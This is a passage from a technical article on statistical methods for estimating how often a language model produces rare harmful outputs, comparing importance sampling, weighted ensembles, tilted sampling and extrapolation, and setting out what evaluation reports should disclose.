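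The pooled denominator matters because averaging the two models' separate estimates would typically give only half the true value. With pooled weights, the evaluator has to compute every answer's probability under both proposals, which takes one more pass over the text per answer. Adding the target as a third component with a 10% share raises the error only to about 4.5%.

Pooling also bounds the mean of w²Φ. If proposal j supplies a share αⱼ of the samples, the pooled mean is at most 1/αⱼ times what that proposal would give alone, so one good proposal among several bad ones is enough to bound it. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) credits a related result to *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling* (Owen and Zhou, 2000). That result uses the fact that each proposal's probabilities add up to 1 to correct the estimate, and it limits the variance relative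 to the best proposal, even when nobody knows which one that is.

Equal shares give the best worst-case result but waste samples when there are many proposals. For a rare event in three dimensions, He and Owen pooled 108 proposals with the target as a 109th component, assuming the user knows roughly where the failures are but not how widely to sample around them. Optimising the shares instead of setting them equal reduced the variance about 25-fold. An evaluator who does this should keep a minimum share for the target, since optimising on sampled weights can favour proposals whose samples happened to miss the large weights.

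None of these guarantees covers a mode that every proposal in the list neglects. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that a fitted mixture may become highly unstable when the failures have several modes and their number is unknown. Its method automatically removes redundant components during fitting, but this can't add a component for failures that never appeared in the samples.

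Pooling repairs a known gap very well, but someone first has to know that mode B exists. Finding one B failure by sampling the target takes 12,500 answers on average, far fewer than the six million needed to measure the failure probability by counting. The failure's weight of 80 under the first proposal reveals the gap, and the evaluator can then build the second proposal from that failure and draw fresh samples from both proposals.

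### Truncating and smoothing the weights

An evaluator who can't improve the proposal can alter the weights instead. A common rule caps every weight at √n times the average weight. In a run of 1,000 samples from the original proposal that contains one B failure, the cap is about 34, so the estimate falls from 0.08 to 0.034. The other 999 out of 1,000 runs contain no B failure and don't change, so the typical estimate is as bad as before. The cap reduces the variance about fivefold, but it also lowers the average over all runs from 10⁻⁴ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a previously unbiased estimator a bias of −46%.

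Pareto smoothing is gentler. This method, from Vehtari and colleagues, is the source of the tail index k̂. It replaces the largest weights with the values expected from the fitted tail and allows none of them to exceed the largest weight in the sample. When the mismatch is gradual, the sampled weights provide some information about the larger ones, and both methods can reduce the total error, though they introduce some downward bias. This bias shrinks as the sample grows because the cap rises with n.

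Neither truncation nor smoothing can represent a mode that the sample doesn't contain. Both also make the remaining estimates look steadier, so an evaluator who uses either should publish the unaltered estimate as well.

### Splitting the target's own answers

Liu and colleagues avoid importance weights by generating text only with the target model. Their weighted ensemble, adapted from a method in molecular simulation, devotes more of the budget to answers that seem to be heading for failure.

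The procedure keeps N partial answers, each with a weight of 1/N at the start. At regular intervals:

1. The target extends every partial answer by some tokens, and the weights stay the same.
2. A grouping rule sorts the partial answers by how promising they look.
3. Within each group, the procedure draws copies at random in proportion to weight, so that all groups end up with about the same number of answers. Each copy gets an equal part of its group's total weight.

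A few promising answers therefore become many copies with small weights, and many unpromising answers shrink to a few with large weights. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that count as failures.

The estimate is unbiased for any grouping rule that uses only the text so far. Let ψ be the probability that the target, continuing from a given partial answer, ends in failure, and take the sum of weight times ψ over all the partial answers. The sum starts at μ, when every answer is empty. Extending the answers under the target doesn't change its expected value, by the definition of ψ. Drawing copies doesn't either, because a partial answer's chance of selection is proportional to its weight and each group's total weight stays the same. At the end, ψ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the estimate.

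A poor grouping rule causes no bias, but redistribution adds variance when partial answers with different values of ψ share a group. Liu and colleagues therefore cluster early partial answers by the model's internal activations and switch to the judge's score once there is enough text to judge.

The method helps if failure develops in stages. Suppose that, in the two-mode example, an answer turns from refusal to compliance only after three unusual steps in a row, each with a probability of about 1 in 23. Of 1,000 refusing answers, about 43 take the first step. The procedure copies these several times, some copies take the second step, and it copies those in turn. The relative standard error of the mode B estimate is then a little under 40%, compared with about 350% for naive Monte Carlo with 1,000 answers. But if the turn depends on a single token with a probability of 1 in 12,500, and every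 refusal is equally likely to reach it, no way of grouping the answers can separate in advance those that will turn. In that case 92% of runs miss mode B, the same as with naive sampling.

In one experiment, the small model trained on children's stories continued a prompt about a girl who finds an old cabinet. About one continuation in 80,000 was toxic. Every method had a budget of 14,336 samples per run. The table also includes twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to score partial answers and uses the scores to steer generation. Estimates and spreads are in units of 10⁻⁵, and the last row gives calculated values for naive Monte Carlo.

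| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Runs returning zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Steering, Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Naive Monte Carlo | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |

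Liu and colleagues judge the methods largely by how close each method's average comes to the reference of 1.24. This comparison can't separate the methods, because the reference rests on about 13 toxic stories in a million and so has a relative standard error of 28%. With 40 runs per method, all the averages lie within about one standard error of the reference.

The spread is more informative. The best grouping reduced the variance by a factor of 2.2 compared with naive sampling, while random groups and the score alone increased it. With random groups, nine runs in ten returned zero, which shows how little unbiasedness guarantees. Even with the best grouping, the spread is larger than the average estimate. Estimates can't be negative, so most were probably too low and a few far too high.

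On StrongREJECT requests, with Llama-3.1-8B and a stated budget of 1,024 samples, the average estimate was 14% too low for disinformation, 16% too low for hate and harassment, and 26% too high for illegal goods. The spread between runs was 0.52, 0.76 and 0.07 percentage points, respectively. Counting failures in 1,024 direct samples would have given spreads of about 0.50, 0.60 and 0.16 points. The method therefore seems to help only with illegal goods, the rarest of the three, though five runs per method give only a rough measure of the spread.

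The weighted ensemble has its clearest advantage when the definition of failure changes. In the toxicity test described earlier, reusing a steered proposal's samples for milder failures gave estimates up to 58% too low, whereas the weighted ensemble with activation-based groups gave estimates within 3% of the direct counts. Its samples represent the target's whole output distribution, so their weights are valid for any event. However, they may include too few samples of a new kind of failure that the original grouping did not favour.

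The method also avoids the software errors discussed earlier, because its weights don't involve token probabilities. Grouping by activations requires access to the model's internals, but grouping by score requires only an interface that can continue a partial answer. Liu and colleagues suggest an outside text-embedding model as another option.

### Sampling from a tilted target

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also work from the target's own distribution, but they tilt it towards high or low values of a score φ:

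p_λ(y) = e^(−λφ(y)) p(y) / Z(λ).

The number λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt, and Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They use several values of λ, from no tilt to a strong one, and pool the samples much as an evaluator pools several proposals. The target's probability cancels from the pooled weight, leaving

w(y) = 1 / Σ αⱼ e^(−λⱼφ(y)) / Z(λⱼ),

where the sum in the denominator runs over the tilts. The constants Z are unknown, so the method estimates them from the same samples by solving a set of simultaneous equations. Dorman and colleagues apply it to a very small story-writing model and ask how often it writes text that is unusually hard to read, or unusually probable or improbable.

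In theory, this is close to the perfect proposal. The weight depends on the output only through its score, so outputs with equal scores keep the proportions they have under the target. If the judge gives A and B failures the same score, every tilted distribution keeps the target's ratio of four B failures to each A failure.

A language model can't generate text directly from a tilted distribution, so Dorman and colleagues draw samples with a Markov chain, which changes one answer step by step. Each step cuts the current answer at some point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, each answer appears in proportion to its probability under the tilted distribution.

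A chain that starts from an A failure can stay in mode A for a long time. To reach mode B in one move, it must cut the answer at the beginning, and the target must then write a refusal that turns into compliance, which takes 12,500 attempts on average. The chain could also get there in two moves by accepting a plain refusal first, but under a strong tilt it rejects nearly all of those. Until it leaves mode A, the chain produces A failures with equal weights, and the sample contains no sign of mode B.

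Yang and colleagues tested the method on their single-token events, allowing it 1.38 times the compute of one of their own 128-sample estimates, including proposal training. It estimated moderately frequent events accurately but never produced a failure when the event was rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small local changes, which make isolated modes hard to reach. A chain stuck in one of several modes would be harder to notice than one that finds no failures, and a test on single tokens gives little evidence of how often that happens with harmful answers.

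### Extrapolating from more frequent failures

Other methods measure failure where it is common and extend the trend to the target. Pernice and Aranguri do this with the blends of a model and its less safe version mentioned earlier. They measure the failure rate at several blends where it is below 50% but still easy to observe, fit a straight line to its logarithm, and read off the value at the target. This method has no weights that could become very large, but it assumes that the line stays straight as far as the target. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail in other settings.

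The two-mode example violates this assumption, but the fit would not reveal it. Suppose the logarithm of each mode's probability changes linearly between the proposal and the target. Mode A falls from 0.5 to 2 × 10⁻⁵, while mode B rises from 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵. The two become equal only when the blend is 90% target, at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ each. With 100 answers per blend, every measurable failure rate comes almost entirely from mode A. The points would fit a line very well, and extending the line to the target would give 2 × 10⁻⁵, the same wrong answer as importance sampling.

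*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extrapolates across prompts. According to Liu and colleagues, the method estimates a behaviour's probability on each of many prompts, models how these probabilities are distributed, and extends the upper end of the distribution to the more extreme prompts that a larger deployment will encounter. Dorman and colleagues note that Jones and colleagues applied it to the production models Claude 3 and 3.5 with a small set of test prompts, and they suggest giving it better estimates for single prompts.

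Extrapolation adds an assumption about the shape of the tail. Suppose 10% of test prompts have a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ and 1% above 10⁻⁴. A straight line on logarithmic scales then puts 0.1% of prompts above 10⁻². If every estimate is five times too low because the proposal misses a mode, the line shifts but keeps its slope, and the forecast probability is also five times too low. If the proposal misses more on the riskiest prompts, the slope is wrong too, and the error grows with the distance extrapolated. The forecast also can't account for kinds of prompts that users will send but the test set lacks.

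### What it costs to rule out a missed mode

Each correction so far requires some knowledge of where the failures are, or samples from the target. We can calculate how many target samples an evaluator needs if they lack this knowledge.

If a failure mode has probability d under the target, n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nd). This falls to 5% when nd = ln 20, or about 3. Excluding a missed mode of probability d at 95% confidence therefore takes about

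3/d samples from the target.

No method of choosing outputs can improve on this figure without an assumption about the failures. Suppose each possible output is a failure with probability d, independently of the others, and no single output is very likely. The total probability of the failures is then close to d. However the evaluator selects outputs, each new one the judge examines is a failure with probability d, whatever the earlier ones were. If the judge examines fewer than about 3/d outputs, the chance of finding no failure is still above 5%.

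Proposals can do better than the figure in practice because real failures resemble one another, so a change that makes one failure more likely tends to make others more likely too. An estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how far this resemblance extends.

For mode B the figure is 37,500 samples. To show that an estimate μ̂ doesn't overlook a mode as large as μ̂ itself, an evaluator needs about 3/μ̂ samples. That is 150,000 when μ̂ is 2 × 10⁻⁵ and three billion when it is 10⁻⁹, as many as naive Monte Carlo would need to find a failure. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed for the estimate, but not for this check.

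The evaluator can, however, limit the more demanding check to outputs that the proposal does not cover well. Let C be the set of outputs that the proposal makes at least 1,000 times likelier than the target does, with that threshold fixed before sampling. Both models' probabilities are available for any output, so the evaluator can always tell whether it belongs to C. A failure mode within C that has probability d under the target has probability at least 1,000d under the proposal. A thousand proposal samples can therefore rule out missed modes within C down to a target probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶, with no assumption about what those modes look like.

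Only failures outside C then require samples from the target. If m target samples contain none, the probability of such failures is below 3/m at 95% confidence. One such failure raises the limit to about 4.7/m, and two raise it to about 6.3/m.

In the two-mode example, A failures belong to C because the proposal makes them 25,000 times more likely, while B failures fall outside C. Suppose the evaluator adds 10,000 samples from the target and finds no failures outside C, which happens 45% of the time. The probability of failure within C is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the upper limit on the probability of failure outside C is 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the total failure probability could be as high as about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. This range contains the true value of 10⁻⁴, which the original 95% interval missed.

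### What an estimate's report should state

Readers can assess an estimate only if they can reconstruct that range from the report and see which assumptions went into the proposal. The table lists the main items, with entries for the two-mode example. The settings in the second row are hypothetical.

| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Failure event, judge and threshold | Dangerous instructions, with or without an opening refusal; the judge's error rates on hand-labelled answers |
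| Target's sampling settings | Temperature 1, no truncation, limit of 500 tokens |
| How the evaluator built the proposal | Altered copy that complies at once or keeps refusing |
| Samples behind the estimate | 1,000 new outputs, about 500 failures |
| Estimate and standard error | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ ± 0.06 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Effective sample size ratio and largest share, failures only | 1 and 0.2% |
| Changes to the weights | None |
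| Direct samples from the target | 10,000, with no failures outside C |
| Upper limit including neglected failures | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Other proposals tried | None |

The last row is important. An evaluator who tried five proposals and published only the steadiest estimate should give all five, since the highest is often the most informative. The evaluator should also report runs discarded as outliers and replace any estimate of exactly zero with the upper limit.

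If the evaluator truncated weights, the report should give the estimate before and after truncation. If the result is extrapolated, the report should state the lowest failure rate observed, so readers can see how many orders of magnitude the fitted line extends beyond the data.

Known failures that were not used to build the proposal deserve a separate entry, listing the importance weight each would have had if sampled from the proposal.
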